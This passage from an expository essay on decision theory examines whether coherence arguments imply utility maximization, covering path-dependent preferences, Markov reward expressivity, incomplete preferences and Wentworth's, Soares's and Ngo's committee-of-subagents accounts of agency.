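*Why Subagents?* gives a general method. Whenever a system's later preferences depend on how it reached a state, we split that state into one state for each way of reaching it, and repeat until no such dependence remains. Wentworth's example is a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but the reverse after coming from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities fits these preferences, since New York would need both a higher and a lower number than Boston. So we split New York into "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside.

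We have to split Boston too. If we left it whole, the traveler would rank New York from Washington above Boston, and Boston above New York from Philadelphia, so transitivity would put one New York above the other. With both cities split, there are four states and two preferences:

- New York, from Washington ≻ Boston, from Washington
- Boston, from Philadelphia ≻ New York, from Philadelphia

Nothing connects the two lines, because no ticket changes where a traveler came from. Someone who has reached New York from Washington cannot exchange that for having reached it from Philadelphia. Wentworth concludes that the traveler does not and cannot have a preference between these two outcomes. The richer description therefore removes the path dependence but violates completeness.

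This hardly matters for the traveler. We can assign 1 to the preferred state on each line and 0 to the other, and these numbers match every choice the traveler will ever face. Using 5 and 4 for the first line would work just as well. Wentworth calls such a function "weak" because it matches every preference but also compares states between which there is no preference. No choice can contradict these extra comparisons, because nobody can offer the traveler a different past.

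In a market, someone can make the corresponding offer. Soares's proposal to record ownership in the outcomes does remove the original conflict. The market still accepts when Alice is richer and refuses when Bob is richer, but the two choices now involve different outcomes.

However, an outsider could offer to move the market from one distribution to the other. Alice would block the move that makes Bob richer, and Bob would block the reverse, so a utility function would have to give both distributions the same number. Suppose the outsider adds a free pepper for Alice to the distribution in which Bob is richer. The market would accept the pepper by itself, so that distribution must now have the higher number, and a market with a utility function would agree to move there. But Alice would still block the move, because her utility would fall from 2.75 to 2.36. The market therefore has a preferential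 gap, which no utility function over ownership can reproduce.

In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth makes a similar point with two offers. In the first, Alice gives up 1 pepper and Bob receives 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives 3 peppers and Bob gives up 2 mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, although accepting both would gain Alice 2 peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Soares answers that capable traders would accept both offers, and that Alice would then give Bob a pepper. That may be true, but traders who compensate each other behave differently from the ones in the example, so his answer changes the system as well as its description.

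### A utility function for any behavior

Adding internal state to the outcomes also works for systems that hardly anyone would call maximizers. In the comments on ChrisHallquist's *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), a reader called Manfred imagined a machine with three memory states that moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No function of the state alone fits this, because B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C. Another reader, timtyler, replied with a function that first checks which state the machine is in:

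| Current state | Utility of A next | Utility of B next | Utility of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The machine maximizes this function at every step. "B, coming from A" and "B, coming from B" are now different outcomes with different utilities, so the contradiction disappears. By the same method, the traveler who keeps paying for taxis between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose would also count as maximizing a utility function.

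Nothing limits the method to three states. Let a history be the complete record of what a system has observed and done. For any system that follows some rule for choosing its next action, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the highest possible score at every step, and any other behavior scores lower. For example, a system that does nothing maximizes the version of U that rewards doing nothing. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, uses much the same construction, with +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other.

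If outcomes are complete histories, a money pump no longer shows that an agent's preferences are intransitive. The diner who pays a penny to go around the circle of pizzas may prefer a history that includes the circle. In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier calls distinguishing options in this much detail "fine individuation". He warns that it could make the axioms trivial, since nobody's behavior could then reveal intransitive preferences.

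The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue against the view that coherence makes advanced AI goal-directed. The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* restates his premises that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed AI, but he regards that as a prediction about people, which no theorem about utility can establish.

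The post calls the argument technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace also argues against Shah. The obvious way to look for such a connection is to limit which utility functions count.

### Restricting the outcomes or the function

Some readers replied to Shah that coherence arguments were never meant to apply to histories. The standard examples in these arguments compare pizzas or cities, which are states of the world at a particular time. If utility can depend only on such states, the diner and the three-state machine are incoherent again.

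This restriction has to be added to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies to any set of outcomes, including histories. It is also hard to specify. A fully detailed state of the world contains traces of the past, such as the diner's memories and the missing pennies, so one must also decide which details to ignore. And a snapshot can leave out things people care about. For example, two chess players may end with the same board position and prize money even though one of them cheated.

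Another reply is based on where systems come from. If training scores an AI system on its results, strategies that run in circles will score poorly, and training will tend to remove them. Natural selection works similarly on organisms. This is a good reason to describe such systems by their results, but it is an empirical one, and it holds only to the extent that training or evolution selected for results.

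One could instead penalize complicated utility functions. The function U(h, a) contains the system's whole rule of behavior, so it is no shorter than a list of everything the system would do. An ordinary utility function is much shorter. If a system ranks ten outcomes without ties, ten numbers summarize its choices between all 45 possible pairs, and the nine choices between neighbors in the ranking are enough to predict the other 36.

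The penalty rules out functions that merely list behavior, but not the rock's constant function, which is as simple as a function can be. The twitching robot also has a simple description, as a maximizer of twitches. But a robot that maximized its lifetime total of twitches would protect its battery, while one whose motors were wired to a random number generator would not. The robot's behavior fits both descriptions until something threatens the battery.

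### Rewards that depend only on the present

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, uses a compromise between states and histories. The agent receives a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and maximizes the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The reward is called Markov if it depends only on the agent's most recent experience. The agent's total score depends on its whole history, but only through a sum of separate moments.

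Unlike utility over histories, Markov reward cannot fit everything. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy assigns an action to each state. A reward expresses the task if it makes every acceptable policy better than every other policy. They prove that some tasks have no such reward. One example is to always move in the same direction on a grid. This task has four acceptable policies, one for each direction, but no reward based on position makes all four better than the rest.

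Another of their tasks shows why. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose its actions don't affect which state comes next. Then a policy's value is xᵢ + yⱼ, where xᵢ is what action i contributes in the first state and yⱼ is what action j contributes in the second. The acceptable policies are worth x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the others are worth x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both of the others.

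Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a goal is just one fixed policy, with a definite action for each state, a Markov reward can always express it. If a goal is a ranking of all policies, Markov rewards are severely limited. For example, an agent might have two scores and try to maximize the lower one. Its best next action may depend on which score has lagged so far, and a reward based only on the current state can't capture that. Skalse and Abate prove that a single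 Markov reward can replace several scores only when the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. They also show that Markov rewards typically can't express tasks about what an agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly what separates Markov reward from utility over histories. They begin with preferences over histories that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so there is a utility function u. The reward for each new experience can then simply be the amount by which it changes u. This always works, but the agent may have to remember its entire past to calculate the reward. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. In terms of utility, it requires that for every experience t there is a factor γ(t), between 0 and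 1, such that for any histories A and B

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same experience to the start of two histories may weaken or erase a preference between them, but can't reverse it. Wentworth's traveler breaks this axiom. The traveler prefers New York to Boston after Washington, so u(New York) must be greater than u(Boston), but prefers Boston to New York after Philadelphia, which requires the opposite. So no Markov reward on cities fits the traveler's preferences.

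Splitting the cities solves this problem, and reinforcement learning has a similar method. In *Reward Machines* (2020), the reward depends on the state of the environment and the state of a small machine that tracks the past. On the grid, the machine only has to store the direction of the first move, and the reward can then be higher for repeating it. These rewards are Markov once the machine's state counts as part of the agent's situation. They still cannot express everything, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep an unlimited count of visits to a place. Limited memory therefore handles many cases of path dependence without making the account trivial.

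Extra memory does not help with preferential gaps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasizes that a goal written as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. One of these is completeness, so the goal cannot leave any two options incomparable. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven ways of representing goals and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward, though they note that Markov reward makes planning computationally easy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend reward machines for preferences that extend over time and sets of utility functions for incomplete preferences.

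### When a redescription predicts something

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also conclude that expected utility theory is only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave. It becomes more informative if we are strict about how outcomes may be described. Abel and Ho mention an experiment that shows what this strictness requires. A rat learns to run to one place in a maze for water, and the experimenters then move the water. Psychologists take it as evidence that the rat had a goal if it soon stops going to the old place, whereas a rat that keeps going there was probably following a habit.

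Before the water is moved, a utility function that rewards reaching water and one that rewards a certain series of turns fit the rat's behavior equally well. Moving the water can distinguish them only because we fixed both in advance. If we could see what the rat did and then add "after the water moved" to the outcomes, with whatever utilities we liked, neither description could fail. So we have to choose the outcomes and their utilities before we see the choices we want to predict.

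The outcomes must also be coarse enough to appear in more than one choice. Otherwise, we can't use what a system does in one situation to predict what it will do in another. The table for the three-state machine has this weakness. It predicts the machine's next move no better than a list of its moves would, and we can't infer anything about the row for B from the numbers in the row for A.

If the description of an outcome includes internal state, we need a way to identify that state without relying on the choices it is supposed to explain. We can check a traveler's ticket to see where they came from, and a market's records to see who owns what. Dreier suggests asking people which differences between options matter to them, but this doesn't work for agents that can't answer, such as bacteria.

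The same function should also work in more than one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can be expressed with a separate Markov reward for each of several environments, but not with a single reward for all of them. It is therefore much easier to fit a new function to each environment than to find one that fits them all, but only the single function lets us predict behavior in a new environment.

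By these standards, recording who owns what is a legitimate way to describe a market. Anyone can look up the owners before making an offer, and the same distribution of goods helps predict the market's response to many different offers. But this description also correctly predicts that the market will refuse to move in either direction between some pairs of distributions, even when one includes an extra pepper, and no utility function is consistent with those refusals.

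## Can a committee of utility maximizers replace the single utility function?

The market's refusals don't fit any single utility function, but they are easy to explain as vetoes by Alice or Bob. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth generalizes this explanation to agency. He proposes that any system with consistent preferences, even one without visible parts, behaves like a committee of utility maximizers that accepts a change only if no member objects.

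### Two members and four pizzas

In Wentworth's example, an agent can have a pizza with plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, or both toppings. It prefers either topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to just one. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. A graph of these preferences has arrows from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from the other, and no path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or back.

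An agent that pays to go around in circles must have a cycle in its graph, so Wentworth calls preferences consistent if there is no cycle. We can then arrange the options in a line so that every arrow points forward (topological sorting). Each option's place in the line is its number in a "weak" utility function like the traveler's, for example 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. But mushroom could equally come before pepperoni, and either order adds a preference the agent does not have.

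Wentworth knew of no standard term for such a function, but economists call it a Richter–Peleg representation. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) points out that if the function assigns two options the same number, we can't tell from the numbers whether the agent is indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

A committee of two fits the agent exactly. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

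| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for any other, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, because these trades leave no member worse off. The pepperoni member vetoes trading pepperoni for mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse. Adding a penny to the mushroom pizza does not change the pepperoni member's vote if that member values pepperoni at more than a penny. The committee therefore has a preferential gap between the pepperoni and mushroom pizzas and is not indifferent.

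The two weak utility functions would also work as the committee's members. One ranks mushroom above pepperoni and the other ranks pepperoni above mushroom, so each member vetoes the trade that the other would accept.

### How many members a system needs

The same method works for any finite graph without cycles. Suppose the system has no preference between A and B, and we add an arrow from A to B. The arrow can't complete a cycle, because that would require a path from B to A, which would mean the system already preferred A. Topological sorting therefore gives a complete ranking that puts B above A and respects all the original preferences. Adding an arrow from B to A instead gives a ranking that puts A above B.

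Suppose a committee has one member for each of these rankings, covering every pair that the system does not rank. If the system prefers one option to another, every member agrees. If it has no preference between two options, at least one member objects to trading either one for the other.

Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved in 1941 that every partial order is the intersection of linear orders, meaning that it contains exactly the comparisons on which some set of complete rankings agree. The smallest number of rankings needed is called its order dimension, which is also the smallest number of members the committee can have. The pizza graph has order dimension 2. If a system ranks every pair of options, only one ranking fits its graph, so a single member is enough. The committee account therefore includes the utility function as a special case, as Wentworth requires of any generalization.

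Some systems need many members. Suppose a menu has ten toppings, and the system accepts a new pizza only if it has every topping on the old one. The system would refuse to trade a pizza with only olives for one with everything except olives, so some member must prefer olives alone to the other nine toppings together. That member can't feel the same way about anchovies. "Everything except olives" includes anchovies, so it must rank at least as high as anchovies alone, and "everything except anchovies" must likewise rank at least as high as olives alone. The member's ranking would then be circular:

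olives alone ≻ everything except olives ≽ anchovies alone ≻ everything except anchovies ≽ olives alone

Each topping therefore needs its own member, and the 1,024 possible pizzas need a committee of ten.

The size of the committee depends more on how many separate concerns the system has than on how many options it faces. A system that accepts a trade only if it loses no peppers and no mushrooms needs two members, however many peppers and mushrooms there are. In one standard model of random partial orders, the dimension grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. Even this slow growth could imply an absurdly large committee for a person, because the world has an astronomical number of possible states. But people's preferences are not random and probably follow far fewer concerns.

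A committee's preferences are always transitive. If no member loses when B replaces C, and none loses when A replaces B, then none loses when A replaces C. A committee therefore cannot represent a system that would accept two small improvements in turn but refuse to make both at once. Wentworth rules out such systems by counting every path of arrows as a preference.

A committee also does not fit a person who prefers tea to water but is indifferent between coffee and either of them. Wentworth's condition for the pizza graph allows such preferences, so it is too weak once indifference is possible. Gorno and Monteiro use a stronger condition, strong acyclicity, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. They prove that this condition is necessary for a weak utility function, and also sufficient if there are finitely or countably many options.

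### Lotteries and sets of utility functions

Wentworth left uncertainty aside in 2019 and called it "a wide-open problem", but economists had already solved part of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that a theory without completeness was possible and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", though they did not develop one. Aumann built such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), but with a single utility function.

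Aumann doubted that rationality requires completeness. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, they prefer the gamble, but they can't say at exactly what probability their preference would change. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof requires a probability at which the person is indifferent, and here there isn't one.

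A committee of two members can represent this person. Both value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, so the gamble's expected utility equals the chance of tea. One member values cocoa at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Both prefer cocoa when the chance of tea is below 40%, and both prefer the gamble when it is above 60%. Between 40% and 60%, they disagree. Raising the chance from 50% to 51% does not settle the disagreement, so the person has a preferential gap between cocoa and the gamble.

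Aumann's single function resembles Wentworth's weak utility. If it assigns cocoa a value of 0.5, it is consistent with all of the person's preferences, but it also ranks cocoa above a gamble with a 49% chance of tea. The person has no preference between the two, and nobody could tell that from the function.

The general theorem comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. They assume that preferences over lotteries are transitive, satisfy independence, and satisfy a continuity condition slightly stronger than the usual one. The condition is that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the limits. For any finite list of outcomes, and for many infinite ones, there is then a set U of utility functions such that

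p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every utility function u in U.

This is the committee's rule, with each member judging lotteries by expected utility. A set with one function gives the original von Neumann–Morgenstern account.

Choices between lotteries reveal more about the members than choices between pizzas do. The pizza committee in the table would not trade pepperoni for a gamble with an 80% chance of both toppings and a 20% chance of plain cheese, because the pepperoni member's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.8. A committee made up of the two weak utility functions has the same preferences over definite pizzas, but it would accept the gamble, because the gamble is worth 2.4 to both members and pepperoni is worth at most 2.

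Dubra and colleagues also prove how far the preferences determine U. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed cone. The cone contains all sums of the functions with positive or zero weights, plus any constant, and the limits of these sums. With a finite list of four or more outcomes, the cone can have a rounded edge, and then no finite committee can represent the preferences.

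### Members with different beliefs

These theorems take probabilities as given, as in a fair lottery. Wentworth conjectures that a consistent, path-dependent system facing uncertainty behaves like a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities and utility function.

A committee whose members have different beliefs can accept deals that it would otherwise have no reason to accept. Suppose the pizza committee has a ticket for a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, and the ticket is worth 0.5 to each member. Someone offers to replace it with a ticket for pepperoni if it rains tomorrow and mushroom if it doesn't. The pepperoni member thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and the mushroom member thinks it is 20%, so each expects a utility of 0.8 and accepts. If they agreed on the chance of rain, the new ticket could not be better for both.

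Economists have a well-established theory for the case in which the committee's members differ only in their beliefs. In Truman Bewley's 1986 model, the decision-maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and one option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares this rule with one that requires the expected utility to be at least as high under at least one distribution. Bewley's rule gives transitive preferences that may be incomplete, while the other rule gives complete preferences that may not be transitive.

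If members can differ in both beliefs and tastes, their choices may not be enough to tell the two apart. A member who gets twice as much utility from prizes when it rains makes the same choices as one who puts twice the odds on rain. To separate beliefs from tastes, economists normally assume that an agent ranks prizes the same way in every state of the world. Duarte (2026) extends the theory to quantum outcomes in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* and explains why this assumption is too weak when preferences are incomplete. The system's preferences include only those that all its members share, so the system can satisfy the assumption even if some members don't. Duarte therefore imposes a stronger condition on each utility function separately.

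With such a condition, a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function, can represent a single ranking of uncertain options. But Wentworth's conjecture is about systems that act, learn and change their internal state over time. The conjecture also needs a definition of exploitation when outcomes are uncertain, which *Why Subagents?* leaves open.

### Keeping what one has or taking either

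In the committee account, an agent with no preference between two options keeps the status quo. Others take having no preference to mean that either option is permissible. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, treats these as separate rules and distinguishes both from putting off the decision. For example, a customer who has one insurance policy and declines another because they can't compare the two is keeping the status quo, while an uninsured customer who stays uninsured because they can't decide between the policies is putting off the decision. When preferences are complete, Gerasimou's model reduces to ordinary utility maximization.

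Bewley proposed the status quo rule, under which a decision-maker keeps what they have unless something better is available. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok later studied choices with a status quo more generally. Wentworth needs this rule because the veto protects the committee from trading in a circle and losing money. An agent willing to take either topping might trade mushroom and a penny for pepperoni, then trade pepperoni for mushroom, and end up a penny poorer. In a committee, the member who prefers mushroom would veto the first trade.

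The status quo rule can look like a preference. When the committee has pepperoni, it refuses mushroom, just as an agent that preferred pepperoni would. An observer can tell the difference only by starting the committee with mushroom and seeing it refuse pepperoni.

A veto also doesn't settle every choice. If the committee has no pizza and can take either pepperoni or mushroom, neither member objects to either one. Gerasimou suggests a rule that might break the tie: choose an option if nothing available is preferred to it and it is preferred to at least one other option. If the menu also includes a burnt pepperoni pizza, which is worse than the ordinary pepperoni but not comparable with mushroom, the rule selects the ordinary pepperoni. Experiments have found that people behave this way, which psychologists call the attraction effect. The burnt pizza doesn't change the members' utilities for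 pepperoni and mushroom, so those utilities alone don't determine what the system does.

*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes an agent by two relations between options. The first contains the comparisons the agent is sure of, and may be incomplete. The second contains what the agent chooses when it has to choose from a pair, so it is complete but may be circular. The paper proves that a single set of rankings can always generate both relations. The agent is sure of a comparison when every ranking in the set supports it, and may choose one option over another when at least one ranking supports that choice.

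### Whether the members exist

The theorems establish only that a system behaves as if it had members, which is true of any system with transitive preferences. We can give each option its own member, who assigns utility 1 to that option and anything at least as good, and 0 to everything else. If the system would refuse to trade A for B, A's member objects because B has utility 0 for it. If the system would accept, B is at least as good as A, so by transitivity every member who assigns 1 to A also assigns 1 to B, and nobody objects. These members only restate the system's preferences, much like a utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does.

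Different committees can produce the same choices, even when the committees are small. We could add a third member to the pizza committee who likes both toppings equally. This member loses only when one of the others does, so its veto never changes the result, and no series of offers could reveal whether it exists. Nakamura and Yanagita find a deeper ambiguity in their models, where two different decision rules can produce the same preferences. Under the first, a person's choice needs the approval of only one of their "selves", but that self needs the support of all its beliefs. Under the second, all the selves must approve, but each needs only one supporting belief. The two descriptions generally use different sets of beliefs.

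We can avoid choosing between committees by keeping every utility function compatible with the preferences. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, constructs this family directly from the preferences and treats it as a single geometric object. This removes the arbitrary choice, but the functions are then possible ways of measuring the agent's preferences, and there is no reason to think of them as parts of the agent.

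The objection matters most for Wentworth's hypothesis that human behavior approximates the choices of a committee. Some readers objected that subagents, in theories of the mind, are something more substantial than incomplete preferences without cycles. Wentworth answered that avoiding cycles is a demanding condition, and that a design built from utility maximizers meets it automatically. Evolution could vary those parts without introducing cycles, while most changes to other designs would waste resources. This is a conjecture, and it supports a single utility maximizer as much as a committee, because neither has cycles.

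If someone could calculate a person's preferences from a complete scan of the brain's connections, Wentworth would bet on them finding several optimizers that negotiate with one another rather than one.

In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, one reader doubted that parts of the mind need to agree unanimously, since a majority might be enough. Another suggested that a decision depends only on the subagents strong enough to block it. This second view may be more realistic, but it makes the account much harder to test, because any choice fits if we can decide afterwards which subagents were strong enough.

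In a market, the committee members are traders anyone can identify, not just notation. But real members don't always have a veto; company boards, for example, vote by majority.

### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, introduced a more ambitious version of the idea in *Coalitional agency* and developed it in 2025 into a sketch of a general theory. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent consists of smaller ones. Ngo wants the same theory to describe parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries.

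*Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on composite agents, similarly requires a group of agents to be the same type of thing as its members. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract does not meet this requirement. Neither does Wentworth's committee, since each member has a single utility function and the committee usually doesn't. It would if members could also have gaps in their preferences. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the individuals and the planner who acts for society each have a set of utility functions, and they reserve judgment when those functions conflict. If a group of such individuals decides by unanimity, we can represent it by combining their sets, so it is the same type of agent as its members.

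Ngo's subagents do more than veto changes. The standard account of how a group becomes one utility maximizer is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo gives the example of Alice and Bob dividing cakes, where each gets the same utility from every extra cake. Maximizing the weighted sum then means giving all the cakes to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, every division of the cakes gives the same sum.

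One critic replied that such an agent would accept an even chance of getting slightly more than twice as many cakes, so both agents could favor, in advance, giving all the cakes to whichever of them is easier to supply. If each extra cake mattered less than the last, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would divide the cakes anyway. Ngo largely accepts this but argues that the bargain is fragile, because both agents have a reason to lie about how easy they are to supply, and whichever gets no cake has a reason to break the agreement.

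Ngo therefore expects subagents to agree on a procedure in which each does best by acting honestly. For example, two people can divide a cake by letting one cut and the other choose. The subagents of a complex agent might bet on a prediction market about what will happen, bid in auctions to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. The market's prices would be the whole agent's beliefs, and the vote would determine its goals. Ngo suspects that utility maximizers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something similar, but has not proved this and calls the work tentative.

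Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out one part of the idea mathematically. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both its predictions and its goals. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it gives that outcome. The composite agent's distribution is

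P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where the weights β add up to 1. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

For example, suppose two members each give a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom a probability of 70%. One gives pepperoni alone 29.9% and mushroom alone 0.1%, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the composite gives both toppings about 95%, because each member nearly rules out the other's second choice. Each member's expected utility rises from about −0.62 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains are possible with three or more outcomes but not with two. They are impossible if the composite simply averages its members' probabilities, which is equivalent to picking one member at random to decide.

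However, their results strengthen the objection that the members are only notation. They prove that any agent of this type can be divided in many ways into any number of distinct subagents. Even when an agent gains by joining a larger composite, some of its own subagents may lose.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to language models, where strengthening a helpful persona can require giving more weight to an opposing one if the model's overall behavior is to stay roughly the same. They use terms like "persona" as heuristic names for components of the probability model, and these components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit in a trained network.

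Critics of Ngo's wider theory object that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. They also point out that a simple chess program searches for good moves using a fixed way of scoring positions, without negotiating subagents. Even when an organism has separate parts, cooperation can make the separation irrelevant to its behavior. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialized organisms, but it acts so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

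Ngo answers that the division stops at subagents with very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, which we can describe as utility maximizers of limited scope. Ngo accepts that coalitions and single utility maximizers would behave alike if they could plan perfectly, but expects that even systems far more capable than people won't plan perfectly.

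## Would a committee turn itself into a single utility maximizer?

In 2019, Wentworth argued that a committee does not need to become a single utility maximizer, because nobody can exploit it as it is. He later withdrew the claim after Soares persuaded him that members who veto each other's trades miss gains that all of them would welcome, and that capable members would make agreements to collect those gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such agreements would give the committee a utility function.

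### Avoiding losses and taking gains

A money pump works on a system that accepts trades it should have refused, but a system can also do badly by refusing trades. Suppose it won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have gained it a mushroom, so it has followed a dominated strategy even though nobody has taken anything from it. The coherence argument works only if capable systems avoid both mistakes, and Soares admits in his dialogue with Wentworth that he had sometimes treated them as the same mistake.

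The Alice and Bob market doesn't make this mistake with small trades in vegetables. If a mushroom is worth less than a pepper, the market trades a mushroom for a pepper. If a mushroom is worth more than half a pepper, it trades a pepper for two mushrooms. At least one of these conditions holds at any price, so the market always accepts at least one of the trades.

The trouble starts when an offer specifies who gains and who loses. The two deals in peppers and mushrooms, for example, failed because Alice vetoed one and Bob vetoed the other. Soares answers that capable traders would accept both deals and then compensate each other. Compensation can make even a single deal acceptable to both. If Alice would lose $1 and Bob would gain $3, Bob can pay Alice $2, leaving each of them $1 ahead.

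Agreeing in advance can work even when side payments are impossible. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the other way around. After the toss, whoever stands to lose the dollar would veto the deal. If the two agree before the toss to accept either deal, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that many real systems don't do this. The pancreas and the thalamus, a region of the brain, do not arrange side payments in ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and traders in real markets coordinate poorly. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. They still dispute how much this matters. Wentworth hopes to learn things from bacteria and markets that also apply to people and machines. Soares is mainly concerned with very powerful AI systems, which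 he expects to leave no free resources behind. Both could be right, in which case the committee would describe an organ or a present-day market well but a highly capable agent poorly.

### Five pizzas and a contract

Wentworth and Lorell's own example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
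| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with cheese and receive three offers. Each offer is to replace their current pizza with one chosen at random from the five, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both would exchange mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any exchange of either for anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse.

Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. John would give up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David would give up his veto on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. Together, the two exchanges would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

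Whether both men benefit depends on how often each exchange comes up. If there were many chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni and few to exchange mushroom for anchovy, David would give up far more than he gained. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. When the men sign, a random draw decides which of the two vetoes to remove. Its probabilities keep the overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same.

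If all five pizzas are equally likely at every offer, this works when John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. The chances of ending up with each pizza are then:

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John gives up his veto | Both give up their vetoes | Contract with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Mushroom | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
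| Pepperoni | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.296 | 0.280 |
| Anchovy | 0.168 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.168 |
| Sausage | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

The last column is 2/9 of the "only John" column plus 7/9 of the "both" column. Compared with no contract, the chance of mushroom falls by 0.048, the chance of pepperoni rises by the same amount, and nothing else changes. Expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.072 for each man. Both would gain from this contract with any utilities that rank pepperoni above mushroom.

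### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the example by defining strongly incomplete preferences. A system has them if it prefers an option B to an option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of the others. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. This is a preferential gap in which the improved option is also available, so no utility function fits these preferences.

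The lottery works in the general case too. We give the system a preference for C over A with probability p, and for B over C with probability q. The chance of ending up with C rises smoothly as p increases and falls smoothly as q increases, so we can choose p and q to leave that chance unchanged. This moves some probability from A to B, which the system prefers.

The other half of the argument is a proof that preferences without strong incompleteness already amount to a utility function. The proof assumes a finite number of options and preferences that are transitive and never circular.

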